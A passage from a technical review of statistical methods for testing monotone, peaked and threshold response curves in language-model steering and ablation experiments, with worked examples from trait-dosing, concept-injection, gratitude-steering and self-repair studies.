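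In all 16 combinations of model and trait with at least two reachable targets, a higher request still produced a higher mean on the test questions. This is good evidence of a rising trend, and the test questions were not used in the fit. But it cannot show that the curves never reverse, because the procedure always selects the smallest strength that reaches the target. If a trait score fell at high strengths, the procedure would not select those strengths.

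### How an isotonic fit hides a reversal

Suppose the last four calibration means, at T = 2.25, 2.5, 2.75 and 3, were 70, 84, 76 and 74. Isotonic regression replaces each of the last three with their average, 78, so the fitted curve ends in a flat stretch that hides the ten-point fall. Because the curve peaks at 78, a request for 80 can't be met, although the model scored 84 at T = 2.5. A request for 78 selects T = 2.5, the left edge of the flat stretch, where the measured score was 84.

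Jin and colleagues describe the fit as a way to get a usable map when the measurements contain "local reversals". This is reasonable if the reversals are noise, but the fit also removes real ones.

If a flat stretch is real, its left edge is a sensible choice, because a larger dose adds nothing to the trait and may reduce coherence. Some of Llama's curves are nearly flat over a wide range. For "evil", the strengths selected for requested intensities of 20 and 40 were T = 0.63 and T = 2.43. Between those strengths, the trait rose by an average of 11 points per unit of T, compared with about 170 on the steep part of the humour curve, and mean coherence fell from 81 to 76.

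The selected dose can also jump at the end of a flat stretch. If the fitted score is 60 from T = 1 to T = 2 and 70 at T = 2.25, a request for 60 selects T = 1 and a request for 61 selects T = 2.025. Oron and Flournoy (2017), in *Centered Isotonic Regression*, treat such stretches as a defect in dose-finding studies, where researchers usually expect the true curve to rise throughout. Their method replaces each pooled block with one point at its average dose and joins the points with straight lines. This removes the jump but still assumes that the curve is monotone.

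### Tests with a monotone curve as the null hypothesis

Statisticians have proposed many tests whose null hypothesis is that a curve is monotone, mostly for data with 50 or more different doses and one observation at each.

Bowman, Jones and Gijbels published one of the best known in 1998. It draws a smooth curve f̂ₕ through the data by local regression, where the bandwidth h sets how wide a neighbourhood contributes to each point of the curve. A small bandwidth follows every wiggle, and a very large one gives nearly a straight line. The test statistic is the critical bandwidth,

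h_crit = min{h : f̂ₕ never falls}.

A large h_crit means that only heavy smoothing can make the curve monotone, which is evidence that the true curve falls somewhere. The cutoff for "large" comes from a bootstrap, which simulates new data sets from the observed data. The researcher takes the smoothed curve at the observed h_crit, adds residuals drawn at random from the original fit, and computes h_crit for the simulated data set. After many repetitions, the test rejects monotonicity at the 5% level if the observed h_crit is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

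*Flatness-Robust Critical Bandwidth* (Kostyshak, 2025) explains why the test fails on curves with flat stretches. Where the true slope is zero, even slight noise makes the fitted slope negative in places, so h_crit is large even though the curve is monotone. That much smoothing also distorts the curve from which the bootstrap generates its artificial data sets. Their critical bandwidths are then too small, and the test rejects too often. The test can also miss real reversals, because the smoothing needed for the flat stretch may erase a dip elsewhere.

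In Kostyshak's simulations with 100 observations, the test wrongly rejected monotonicity in 13% of samples for a flat line and in half of samples for a monotone curve with a flat part. With 10,000 observations, it rejected monotonicity for the second curve every time. Kostyshak corrects this by computing a confidence band for the slope, leaving out the doses where the band includes zero, and testing the rest. This reduced false rejections to 5% or less. Steering curves often level off, so the problem would arise regularly in intervention sweeps.

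Other tests avoid choosing a single bandwidth:

- **Running slopes.** Hall and Heckman fit straight lines to short runs of neighbouring observations and look for the most negative slope.
- **Weighted pairs.** Ghosal, Sen and van der Vaart count how often the larger dose in a pair has the smaller response, giving more weight to pairs in one neighbourhood at a time. Chetverikov (2012), in *Testing Regression Monotonicity in Econometric Models*, also uses the size of each difference and searches many weightings for the strongest evidence of a fall.
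- **Local means.** Baraud, Huet and Laurent (2005), in *Testing Convex Hypotheses on the Mean of a Gaussian Vector*, divide the observations into blocks and compare the mean of each block with the means of all later blocks.
- **Least concave majorants.** If a curve never rises, its running total is concave, meaning that it never bends upwards. Akakpo, Balabdaoui and Durot (2014), in *Testing monotonicity via local least concave majorants*, measure how far the running total lies below the lowest concave curve that covers it. They do this on many intervals, so a rejection also shows where the reversal is. To test for a rising curve, the researcher changes the sign of the responses.
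- **Constrained splines.** Wang and Meyer fit a curve made of joined quadratic pieces and take its smallest slope at the joins as the statistic. They simulate the critical value from a second fit that cannot fall.

None of these tests is best for every curve. *Decomposition with Monotone B-splines* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2024) compared several of them on simulated data, including the curve y = x³, which always rises but is almost flat near zero. With 100 observations, the critical bandwidth test wrongly rejected monotonicity for this curve in 20% of samples at the highest noise level, and the spline test did so in 84% at the lowest. The test of Ghosal and colleagues never rejected monotonicity for any of the rising curves. But at the same sample size it also never detected a mild dip, which the critical bandwidth test found every time when the noise was low.

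### The largest drop between two doses

An intervention sweep has few doses and many answers at each, so the local-means test suits it best, and the doses themselves can serve as the blocks. For every pair of doses i < j, the researcher divides the drop in the mean response by its standard error and keeps the largest result:

D = max over i < j of (ȳᵢ − ȳⱼ) / se(ȳᵢ − ȳⱼ).

A large D is evidence that the response falls somewhere. D must exceed the critical value for a single comparison, because the largest of many drops is often large by chance.

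The critical value should come from a flat curve. A steeply rising curve rarely produces a large drop by chance, and a flat one does so most often. Baraud and colleagues prove that a flat curve is the worst case for their test, so a critical value that limits false rejections to 5% there does so for every monotone curve. When the same questions appear at every dose, a bootstrap can produce this value:

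1. Average the answers to each question at each dose.
2. Subtract the mean of each dose from its scores, so that the curve becomes exactly flat while the noise stays the same.
3. Draw questions at random with replacement, keeping each question's scores at all doses together.
4. Compute D for the new sample, including its standard errors.
5. Repeat several thousand times and take the value that 5% of the results exceed.

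Keeping each question's scores together when bootstrapping preserves the correlation between scores at different doses. *Persona Dosing* uses ten questions, which is few for a bootstrap, and several dozen would be better.

If the means are independent and have equal standard errors, the critical value is about 2.5 for five doses, between 2.7 and 2.8 for seven, and a little over 3 for thirteen, compared with 1.64 for a single pair chosen in advance. In the invented seven-dose sweep on subject–verb agreement, the final drop gives D = 1.3 with 500 questions per dose and D = 4.1 with 5,000, so we can reject a monotone curve only in the larger experiment.

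Chetverikov points out that setting the critical value as if the true curve were flat reduces the test's power when much of the curve rises steeply. A sweep that climbs from 5 to 80 over its first six doses is very unlikely to contain a reversal between the first dose and the sixth, but including that pair in the test still raises the critical value. Chetverikov's procedures identify the parts of the curve that clearly rise, then lower the critical value to account for them.

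### A flat curve passes the test

A flat curve never falls, so it passes the test 95% of the time by design. In the Llama experiment on injected concepts, for example, the largest drop in detection accuracy at layer 24 is 1.9 points, between strengths 1 and 3. If each mean has an independent standard error of 1 point, as the earlier calculations assumed, D is 1.3, well below 2.5. The test therefore does not reject a rising curve, although accuracy was highest at the lowest strength. The mirror-image test would not reject a falling curve either, since the largest rise is only 0.7 points.

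Reporting "no significant reversal" at layer 24 would be correct, but the phrase would also describe the steep rise at layer 0. With five doses and a standard error of 1 point, a single drop must be about 4.7 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

More sophisticated tests can miss reversals too. Salomond (2013), in *Testing un-separated hypotheses by estimating a distance*, simulated a falling line with a small bump in the middle. Akakpo and colleagues' test detected the bump in 4% of samples.

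### Bounding the largest reversal

To support the claim that a curve is monotone, the researcher can calculate how large a reversal the data still allow. For each pair of doses, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the true drop is

(ȳᵢ − ȳⱼ) + 1.64 × se(ȳᵢ − ȳⱼ).

The largest of these limits is a 95% upper limit on the largest true reversal between any two tested doses. If it is below a margin chosen in advance, the data support the claim that no true reversal between tested doses is larger than that margin.

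This calculation needs no correction for the number of pairs. The limit for the pair with the largest true drop is too low only 5% of the time. The overall limit is at least as high as that one, so it is too low at most 5% of the time.

The table applies both methods to four layers of the Llama sweep, again with an assumed standard error of 1 point.

| Layer | Change in accuracy from strength 1 to 5 | Largest drop | D (critical value 2.5) | Upper limit on a reversal |
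|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +37.8 | none | below 0 | 1.9 |
| 4 | +20.5 | none | below 0 | 0.3 |
| 12 | +2.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 3.3 |
| 24 | −1.2 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 4.2 |

The test does not reject a monotone curve at any of these layers, but the limits on the size of a reversal differ greatly. At layers 0 and 4, any reversal is small compared with the rise. At layer 12, the data are consistent with a reversal larger than the measured rise. Layer 0 has a higher limit than layer 4 because its curve is almost level from strength 4 to strength 5, where a small fall is hard to exclude. If the standard error were 5 points, the limit at layer 0 would be about 11 points, still less than a third of the rise.

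Salomond derives a similar measure using Bayesian statistics, which assigns probabilities to the possible true curves. The method calculates the probability that the largest reversal is within a tolerance. If wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting monotonicity are equally bad, it accepts monotonicity when this probability is at least one half. That is weak support for claiming that a curve is monotone, and a researcher could require 95% instead.

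A stronger claim is that the true response rises at every step. Zhao and Kaplan (2025), in *Multiple Testing of a Function's Monotonicity*, test the null hypothesis at each step that the response does not rise there, and limit the chance of even one false rejection to 5%. The steps where the test establishes a rise form an "inner" set. An "outer" set contains every step where the data do not rule out a rise.

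At layer 4, with Holm's correction for multiple tests, the inner set contains the three steps from strength 2 to strength 5. At layer 0 it contains only the first step, from 59.5 to 94.1%, because the later gains are too small to establish. The outer set contains all four steps at both layers. Zhao and Kaplan note that researchers rarely have enough evidence to establish a rise everywhere. If the curve levels off, no number of questions can establish one, but adding questions keeps lowering the upper limit on the size of a reversal.

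Based on the typical targeting error, a margin of about 5 points seems reasonable for trait dosing, since a smaller reversal would matter little beside the other errors. With 13 strengths, all 78 pairs would need an upper limit on the reversal below 5 points. Pairs on opposite sides of a steep rise would pass easily. On a flat stretch, a pair with identical measured means would pass only if the standard error of their difference were below about 3 points, and a pair with a small measured drop would need a smaller standard error. The test covers only the strengths in the sweep, so it could miss a narrow dip between two neighbouring strengths.

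## Trait expression that rises and then falls: how to test for a peak

Trait dosing needs a curve that never reverses, but some researchers report that steering curves follow what they call an inverted U. The trait grows stronger as the coefficient increases, then fades as the text breaks down. A test for this shape has to establish both the rise and the later fall.

### Fifty behaviours at coefficients from 1 to 20

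In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. These included personality traits, misaligned behaviours such as deception, stock characters such as pirates, public figures such as Marie Curie, and formatting habits. They added each steering vector at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. GPT-4.1 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for trait expression, coherence and relevance to the question.

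The paper reports that trait expression rises at small coefficients, peaks at low to moderate ones and then declines, while coherence and relevance drop towards zero. It bases this on plots of average curves and does not test for a peak. Its only significance tests examine whether behaviours with more widely separated positive and negative examples are easier to steer, and they found no relationship (r = −0.05, p = 0.76).

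The paper supports the fall better than the rise. Most behaviours had a negative slope over the whole range, which fits either an early peak or a decline from the start. If the peak comes early, the evidence for a rise depends on the first few coefficients, but the sweep starts at 1 and has no unsteered score to compare them with. A minority of behaviours, mostly formatting habits, benefited from stronger steering. For a "vegan" persona, vectors computed from few examples peaked at lower coefficients, while those from many examples kept improving as the coefficient grew. The position of a peak therefore depends partly on how well the researcher estimated the vector.

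### Why the probability of a single word peaks

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, worked out mathematically how steering strength should affect a simplified language model. They assume that:

- Every token belongs to exactly one concept, and all the tokens in a prompt belong to the same concept.
- The probability of a next token depends on the prompt only through whether the two share a concept, and is higher if they do.
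- The model has learned the probabilities in its training data perfectly.
- The model stores one activation vector per prompt and multiplies it by a fixed matrix to get the logits.

They acknowledge that the first assumption is unrealistic, since real prompts mix concepts and abstract concepts rarely correspond to a fixed list of words.

The steering vector is the average activation on prompts about the target concept minus the average on other prompts. For each token z, let M(z) be its average log-probability after the first group of prompts minus its average after the second. In this model, steering with strength α adds αM(z) to the token's logit, apart from a constant shared by all tokens. The steered probability is then

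p_α(z) = p₀(z) e^{αM(z)} / Σ p₀(z′) e^{αM(z′)},

where p₀ is the unsteered probability and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

The probability of a token z rises as long as M(z) is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Stronger steering shifts probability towards tokens with high M, which raises this average. Once the average passes M(z), the probability of z starts to fall. Each token's probability therefore has a single peak, except that it always rises for tokens with the highest M and always falls for tokens with the lowest M.

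In an invented three-word vocabulary, for example, "cruel" (M = 2) and "dark" (M = 1) belong to the target concept, and "table" has M = 0.

| Strength | "cruel" (%) | "dark" (%) | "table" (%) | Target concept in total (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 9 | 90 | 10 |
| 2.25 | 34 | 32 | 34 | 66 |
| 5 | 94 | 6 | below 1 | above 99 |

The probability of "dark" peaks at 2.25 and then falls because "cruel" displaces it, but the total probability of the concept's tokens keeps rising along an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid. Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, this total never falls, because every target token has a higher M than every non-target token.

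Their third result concerns cross-entropy, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. For small α it increases by about ½α² times the variance of M, averaged over prompts. The increase has no linear term because a perfectly trained model is already at the minimum. At large strengths the simplified model no longer resembles a real transformer, which rescales the residual stream before computing logits. A large enough steering vector swamps everything else in the stream, so the logits approach a fixed set of values that don't depend on the prompt, and cross-entropy levels off. (A plateau of this kind is no evidence that the intervention has saturated a specific mechanism.)

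### Checks on eleven models

Taimeskhanov and colleagues compared these predictions with eleven real models, from a one-layer network with 9 million parameters to Qwen 3 with 8 billion. They steered towards 12 concepts, including joy, evil and medicine, and judged the shapes from plots.

Single-token probabilities matched the theory well. Most of the plotted probabilities rose and then fell, and a few kept rising. The model computes these probabilities directly, so they contain no sampling noise, and a peak on one prompt is real for that prompt and vector. A statistical test is needed only to generalise to other prompts, where the peak may lie elsewhere. The plots include only tokens that ranked among the eight most probable at a strength of 200, so they underrepresent tokens whose probability peaked early and then fell to almost nothing.

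Cross-entropy also behaved as predicted. On a million tokens of web text, it was U-shaped around zero and flat at large strengths.

The evidence for a rising sigmoid is weaker. At each steering strength, Taimeskhanov and colleagues sampled 32 completions of each of 12 prompts and had another model, Gemma 3 12B, judge whether the concept was present. They describe the prediction of a sigmoid as "more often true than false". When they steered Gemma 3 1B towards "evil", the curve rose, dipped and rose again. At low strengths, the judge had counted words such as "cold" and "sad" as evil. A stricter judging prompt removed most of the early peak, so the original scoring had largely created it.

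The scoring rule may also explain why Taimeskhanov and colleagues found mostly rising curves where Bas and Novak found peaks. They told their judge to answer yes if any word was linked to the concept, even if the text made no sense. A string of repeated violent words would count as evil under this rule. Bas and Novak's judge scored how far the response exhibited the trait, using a separate rubric for each trait, and might give the same string a low score. The theory is about the probability of words, so it doesn't rule out a fall in trait expression as judged by a reader.

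### Unimodal regression

Unimodal regression finds the curve closest to the data among all curves that rise to a single peak and then fall. It extends isotonic regression, and *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem* (2019) describes a simple way to compute it:

1. Split the doses into a lower and an upper group.
2. Fit a never-decreasing curve to the lower group and a never-increasing curve to the upper group.
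3. Add up the squared errors of the two fits.
4. Repeat for every possible split, including those that leave one group empty, and keep the fit with the smallest total.

As an invented example, suppose a sweep at doses 1 to 7 gives mean trait scores of 30, 52, 48, 70, 55, 59 and 40.

| Last dose in the lower group | Total squared error |
|---|---|
| none | 881 |
| 1 | 283 |
| 2 | 250 |
| 3 | 16 |
| 4 | 16 |
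| 5 | 121 |
| 6 | 129 |
| 7 | 470 |

The two best splits lie on either side of dose 4 and give the same curve: 30, 50, 50, 70, 57, 57, 40. The fit averages 52 and 48 to 50 on the way up, and 55 and 59 to 57 on the way down. The last row is the ordinary isotonic fit, which is much worse because it cannot decrease.

A unimodal fit does not establish that a peak exists, because curves that only rise or only fall also count as unimodal. The fit is therefore always at least as close to the data as an isotonic one, whether or not the true curve has a peak. The best-fitting peak may also not be unique. In *Adaptive Risk Bounds in Unimodal Regression*, Chatterjee and Lafferty (2015) attribute this to the fact that the average of two unimodal curves need not be unimodal. For means of 60, 50 and 60, for example, a falling curve and a rising curve fit equally well. They also prove that when the noise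 is similar at every dose, not knowing where the peak lies only slightly reduces the overall accuracy of the estimated curve.

Uneven noise is a bigger problem. Baraud (2026), in *Isotonic least squares is robust to heteroscedasticity, unimodal least squares is not*, constructs an example in which only one point is noisy. That point can pull the fitted peak to the wrong place, and in at least 30% of large samples the error does not shrink as the number of points grows. An isotonic fit avoids this because its error depends on the average noise level, so one bad point matters less as the sample grows. In the invented sweep, if the last mean were 90 instead of 40, the fitted peak would move from dose 4 to dose 7. Steering sweeps are vulnerable to such false peaks because the highest doses often produce the most erratic answers. Weighting each mean by the inverse of its squared standard error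 reduces the risk.

### Why a quadratic fit misleads

Researchers in economics and psychology usually look for a peak by fitting a quadratic, y = a + bx + cx². If c is significantly negative and the fitted maximum lies within the range of the data, they report an inverted U. This method fails for curves that level off, as steering curves often do.

Take the curve 100x/(x + 1), which always rises, at seven doses without any noise.

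| x | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True value | 0 | 50 | 66.7 | 75 | 80 | 83.3 | 85.7 |
| Quadratic fit | 8.3 | 38.9 | 62.0 | 77.8 | 86.1 | 87.0 | 80.5 |

The least-squares quadratic peaks near x = 4.6 and falls by 7 points by x = 6. This decline is an error, but a reader could not detect it from the R² of 0.95 or the significant squared term (p = 0.02). Unimodal regression would reproduce the true values and put the highest point at the last dose.

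Simonsohn (2025), in *Bending Over Backwards*, explains that a quadratic cannot rise steeply and then stay flat, so if it bends enough to follow a steep start, it has to turn down later. The fitted downturn at high doses then comes from the data at low doses. Simonsohn's example is a published claim that people are most creative with moderate use of AI. When Simonsohn removed the participants who used AI least, the inverted U disappeared, even though all the data from the supposedly falling part remained.

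### Tests for a peak

Lind and Mehlum's *With or Without U?* (2007) improved on the usual quadratic method. Its null hypothesis is that the rise or the fall is missing. Rejecting it requires the fitted curve to have a significantly positive slope at the lowest dose and a significantly negative slope at the highest. The researcher runs a one-sided test on each slope and uses the larger p-value. Equivalently, a 90% confidence interval for the position of the peak must lie entirely within the tested range.

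Testing the slope at each end of the range guards against reporting a peak that lies too close to one end. In Lind and Mehlum's example, on income and inequality in 29 countries, the squared term was 2.9 standard errors from zero, but the slope at the highest income was only 1.85 standard errors below zero.

The test still assumes that the researcher knows the form of the curve. Kostyshak (2017), in *Non-Parametric Testing of U-Shaped Relationships*, and Simonsohn (2017), in *Two-lines*, object that researchers rarely do. The curve 100x/(x + 1) rises at every dose, but the fitted slope at x = 6 is −10.2 points per unit of dose. With 100 independent answers per dose and a standard deviation of 20 points between answers, this slope would typically be about seven standard errors below zero. The test would almost always report a peak that does not exist, and collecting more answers would strengthen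 the false result.

Simonsohn's alternative, the two-lines test, fits one straight line to the low doses and another to the high doses. The result counts as an inverted U only if the first slope is significantly positive and the second is significantly negative. The curve doesn't have to be made of straight lines, because each slope only estimates an average trend. For 100x/(x + 1), lines fitted to doses 0 to 3 and doses 4 to 6 have slopes of 24.2 and 2.9. Both are positive, so the test correctly finds no peak. The test also found no significant inverted U in the data on AI and creativity (p = 0.81).

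Choosing where to divide the doses is the hard part. Simonsohn's "Robin Hood" procedure moves the boundary so that the line with the weaker evidence includes more data. An R function, *twolines*, automates the test. Yair Heller discovered that the original version produced about 20% false positives instead of 5% if the noise was larger on a flat part of the curve than elsewhere. Simonsohn fixed this with robust standard errors, which do not assume equal noise.

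The two-lines test is limited in short sweeps because each line may be fitted to very few points. With seven doses, one of the lines has at most three. The test can also miss a small fall at the last dose, because the second line may still be flat or rising overall. A significant result shows that the curve tends to rise and later fall, which is also true of some curves with two peaks.

The Mack–Wolfe test uses ranks and comes from settings such as drug testing, where high doses may be toxic. According to the software reference site RDocumentation, the null hypothesis is that all doses have the same effect, and the alternative is an "umbrella" that rises to some dose and falls after it, with at least one real change. If the peak is specified in advance, the test applies the Jonckheere–Terpstra count to the doses up to the peak, then to the doses from the peak onwards with the expected order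 reversed. If the peak is unknown, the researcher estimates it and computes the p-value by randomly reassigning responses to doses.

Like the ordered tests for a rising curve, the Mack–Wolfe test only rules out a flat line, so it cannot prove a fall. Suppose a researcher tests for a peak at x = 5 in the curve 100x/(x + 1), which keeps rising and has no peak. Of the 16 pairs of doses that the test compares, all except the step from 5 to 6 are in the expected order. With enough answers per dose, the test would still decisively reject its null hypothesis.

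Researchers can also compare the doses directly, as in the test for the largest drop. A curve has a peak if the response at some dose is higher than at both an earlier dose and a later one. Suppose each mean in the invented sweep with a score of 70 at dose 4 has an independent standard error of 3 points. The rise of 40 points from dose 1 is 9.4 times its standard error, and the fall of 30 points to dose 7 is 7.1 times its standard error. If the researcher picked these doses after seeing the data, both ratios must exceed about 2.95, the critical value for comparing all pairs of seven means in both directions. If the doses came from an earlier experiment, 1.64 is enough for each.

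This establishes at least one peak. To claim only one, the researcher also has to bound any second rise, using the same kind of upper limit as for reversals. After dose 4 the largest increase is 4 points, from 55 to 59, and the upper limit on that rise is 11 points. Kostyshak's version of the critical bandwidth test also checks the number of peaks, by measuring how much smoothing the data need before the curve has at most one turning point. A monotone curve also passes this test, so it cannot replace a test for the rise and the fall.

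In a 2017 blog post, *post publication review succeeds two lines edition*, the statistician Andrew Gelman praises the exchange between Heller and Simonsohn but rejects the framework of hypothesis tests and false-positive rates that both use. One alternative is to study the causes of the peak separately. In steering, a peak probably combines a growing push towards the trait with growing damage to the text. A researcher learns more by measuring both than by testing only whether their combined effect turns down, but has to decide how to treat answers too damaged to score.

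### Answers that cannot be scored

Bas and Novak treated an answer as missing if the judge refused to score it or put less than a quarter of its probability on numbers. They do not report how many answers were missing at each coefficient. If that number grows with the coefficient, each point on the curve is based on a different selection of answers.

Discarding incoherent answers can hide a real fall in trait expression or create a false one. If the incoherent answers no longer express the trait, the average over the remaining ones stays high while fewer and fewer answers show it. A false fall can appear when the incoherent answers score higher than the coherent ones. Suppose all answers at a moderate dose are coherent and score 65 for the trait. At a higher dose, half are incoherent and score 90, and the other half are coherent and score 50. The average over all answers has risen to 70,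 but a researcher who discards the incoherent ones will report a drop from 65 to 50.

Fan (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?*, gives enough detail to measure the problem. Fan had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answer questionnaires as 100 real survey participants, based on a profile of each. Fan added a gratitude direction to the model's activations instead of asking it to write about feeling grateful. Three questions then measured the emotion on a scale from 1 to 7, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the numbers from the answers. If extraction failed, Fan generated the answers once more. If it failed again, Fan left the participant out at that steering strength.

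The first three columns below come from Fan's results, and the other two follow from them.

| Strength | Usable answers (%) | Mean of usable answers | Mean with failures scored 0 | Range with failures anywhere from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.85 |
| 1.8 | 100 | 3.97 | 3.97 | 3.97 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 4.55 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| 3.2 | 97 | 5.72 | 5.55 | 5.58 to 5.76 |
| 3.9 | 72 | 6.19 | 4.46 | 4.74 to 6.42 |

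Fan reports a monotone increase, which is correct for the usable answers. With failures scored as zero, the same data show a peak at 3.2. If we treat the two top doses as independent samples, trait expression rises by 2.8 standard errors between them among usable answers, but falls by 3.3 when failures count as zero. Both changes are statistically significant, so a test for a peak gives opposite results depending on how the researcher handles failures.

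Scoring failures as zero makes sense if the aim is to produce usable output that shows the trait. But it doesn't measure how grateful the model appears, and its effect depends on whether steering is meant to raise or lower the score. In Fan's second experiment, steering was meant to lower the model's sense of control, again on a scale from 1 to 7. At the top strength, 77% of answers were usable after up to three attempts, and their mean was 2.39. Scoring the failures as zero lowers the mean to 1.84, because it treats every unreadable answer as an extreme success.

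Bounding avoids having to choose a score for failed answers. The researcher gives every failed answer first the lowest possible value and then the highest, and reports the range. For gratitude, the change from strength 3.2 to 3.9 could be anything from a fall of 1.0 to a rise of 0.8, even before allowing for sampling error, so we can't tell from these data whether the curve turns down. But the rise from strength 0 to 3.9 is at least 0.9 points whatever the missing scores are. The width of the range at each strength is the share of failed answers times the length of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 100, if 28% of the answers fail, the range is 28 points wide.

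Bounds can be too cautious because they allow every failed answer to take an extreme value. A researcher can instead calculate how low the missing scores would have to be to reverse the conclusion. Assuming the few failures at 3.2 resembled the usable answers there, the curve would turn down only if the 28 failures at 3.9 averaged below 4.5, compared with 6.19 for the usable answers. Whether such a low average is plausible depends on what the failures look like. Some may be readable answers in the wrong format, which a person could score, while others may be gibberish with no meaningful gratitude score.

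When some answers are gibberish, the clearest option is to plot the share of usable answers and the mean trait score among them as separate curves, and test each one. In Fan's gratitude experiment, the share of usable answers falls from 97% to 72% at the last step while the mean score rises from 5.72 to 6.19. A single inverted U would not show whether the trait faded or the model stopped producing readable answers. Bas and Novak already plot coherence and relevance beside the trait score. Adding the share of missing answers at each coefficient would show how far their reported fall could depend on the answers they left out.

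## Removing a signal by degrees: a straight line or a switch

When researchers ablate an important component of a language model, the model's behaviour often changes less than they expected because other components seem to compensate, an effect called self-repair. One explanation is that backup components switch on once the damage is large enough, which would give a response curve with a threshold. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues instead that the compensating components already oppose the ablated one in the undamaged model, and that this opposition shrinks in proportion to how much of that component's signal is removed.

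A complete ablation gives only one point on the curve and can't distinguish a switch from a proportional response, so Ahmad and colleagues removed the signal gradually.

### One axis for every ablation

Ahmad and colleagues had models judge whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false counterpart that differed only in the fact asserted. In each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, they identified one or two neurons (the core) that account for 53 to 57% of the model's preference for the right answer.

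Suppose a core neuron has activation a on one statement and a′ on its partner. Let m be the midpoint of the two and Δ = a′ − a the difference. The dose λ sets the neuron to

a(λ) = m − λΔ/2.

At λ = 1 the neuron keeps its natural activation. At λ = −1 it takes its partner's value, which fully inverts the signal. At λ = 0 it sits midway between the two and carries no information about which statement the model is reading. The intervention grows as λ falls. Between 1 and −1 the neuron stays between two activations that really occur, and Ahmad and colleagues treat this as the natural range.

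Ablating the neuron to a fixed value v corresponds to the dose λ = 2(m − v)/Δ. For example, suppose the activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which goes past a full inversion. The dose on the false statement is +2, which makes the signal twice as strong as normal.

The other common methods don't control the dose either:

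- **Mean ablation** gives the pair above a dose of 0 if the neuron's average is 2, but a true statement at 2.6 with a partner at 2.4 gets −5. Pairs with a small difference get the largest doses. In the experiments, doses reached 5.1 in size.
- **Resample ablation** copies the activation from a randomly chosen prompt. If that prompt is of the same kind, the dose is near 1 and almost nothing changes. If it is of the opposite kind, the dose is near −1.

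An average over prompts therefore mixes different doses, which can blur a sharp bend in the curve.

### Lines fitted at three doses

Ahmad and colleagues selected later components whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false". The core can influence 81 of them, mostly single neurons. To measure a component's contribution at a given dose, they replaced its activation with its value on the partner statement, with the core dosed in the same way. The contribution is the resulting fall in the margin between the logits of the right and wrong answers. A negative contribution means the component was lowering that margin.

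A switch would keep the contribution at its resting value until some dose and change it only beyond that dose. A proportional response gives a straight line,

E(λ) = own + γλ,

where γ is the slope and "own" is the contribution when the core carries no signal. Ahmad and colleagues fitted this line at λ = 1, 0 and −1, with one slope for both kinds of statement and a separate intercept for each. Each mean came from 478 to 598 pairs of statements, depending on the model.

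After a correction for multiple tests, 68 of the 81 components had a slope reliably different from zero. For 52 of these, γ was negative, so their contribution rose as the core's signal was removed. In Gemma, the strongest of them went from contributing −2.1 logits toward the right answer to contributing +3.9 at the largest dose, summed over the two kinds of statement.

Ahmad and colleagues fixed the lines before testing two new doses, λ = ½ and −½. The lines explained 65 to 91% of the variance in the new means, depending on the model, and the typical error was 9% of a component's range. Beyond λ = −1, most responses levelled off, so the team claims a straight-line relationship only within the natural range.

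### What the held-out doses can rule out

Ahmad and colleagues caution that being able to predict the half doses shows only that the response is smooth, not that it is a straight line. Joining neighbouring measured points fitted the 324 held-out means better than the line did, and a quadratic through the three original doses fitted better still. The sum of squared errors, in units of the squared standard error, was 7,501 for the line, 1,929 for the joined points and 1,188 for the quadratic. If the line were exactly right, its sum would be only a few hundred.

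Curvature may explain only part of this difference. The line uses one slope for true and false statements, while the other two methods treat them separately. The contribution of Gemma's strongest opposing neuron rises by 1.89 logits on true statements and 1.33 on false ones as λ goes from 1 to −1, so one slope can't fit both. Adding a quadratic term to the shared line removed only 3 to 9% of its misfit.

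The paper reports no fit of a switch, but we can calculate how a switch would have done on the half-dose test. Suppose a component stays at its resting value until λ = 0 and then rises linearly. A line fitted at 1, 0 and −1 would miss the two half doses by only 8% of the range, with an R² of 0.89 at those doses. The test would therefore have given much the same result for a switch at the midpoint as for a nearly straight response.

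Another of the paper's checks is more informative. Ahmad and colleagues also left out λ = 0, fitted the line to the other four doses and predicted the missing mean. For a switch at the midpoint, the error would be 38% of the range. The median error was 9%, so most of these components do not switch on at the midpoint. (The comparison is rough, because the paper measures errors against a range that covers both kinds of statement.)

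An earlier switch is harder to exclude. If the bend were at λ = ½, leaving out that dose would give an error of 19%, but the median observed error was again 9%. If the bend came a tenth of the way from λ = 1 to −1, the error would be about 6%, which is indistinguishable from a slight curve in these data. Since half of the errors are above the median, some components may have a later bend.

### Segmented regression

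The direct way to look for a bend is segmented regression, which fits two straight lines that meet at a breakpoint κ:

y = a + bx + d(x − κ)₊.

The last term is zero up to κ and equals d(x − κ) beyond it, so the slope is b before the break and b + d after it. When b = 0, the model describes a switch with a flat start, often called a hinge.

For a fixed κ this is ordinary linear regression, so a grid search tries many values of κ and keeps the one with the smallest squared error. For example, Khalil and Leung (2026) use this search in *Model Order Selection for Overparameterized Hidden Markov Models* to find the point where adding states to a statistical model stops adding much structure.

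The larger doses in the ablation study are an example. Let x be the dose as a multiple of the full step from the natural activation to the partner's, so x = 1 is full inversion and higher doses overshoot. On true statements, the strongest opposing neuron in Qwen contributed −2.86, −0.50, 2.93, 3.95 and 4.08 logits at x = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4.

| Breakpoint κ | Squared error |
|---|---|
| none (straight line) | 4.11 |
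| 1 | 2.84 |
| 1.5 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 2.39 | 0.19 |
| 2.5 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 1.05 |

The best fit rises by 2.9 logits per step up to κ = 2.39 and by 0.13 after it.

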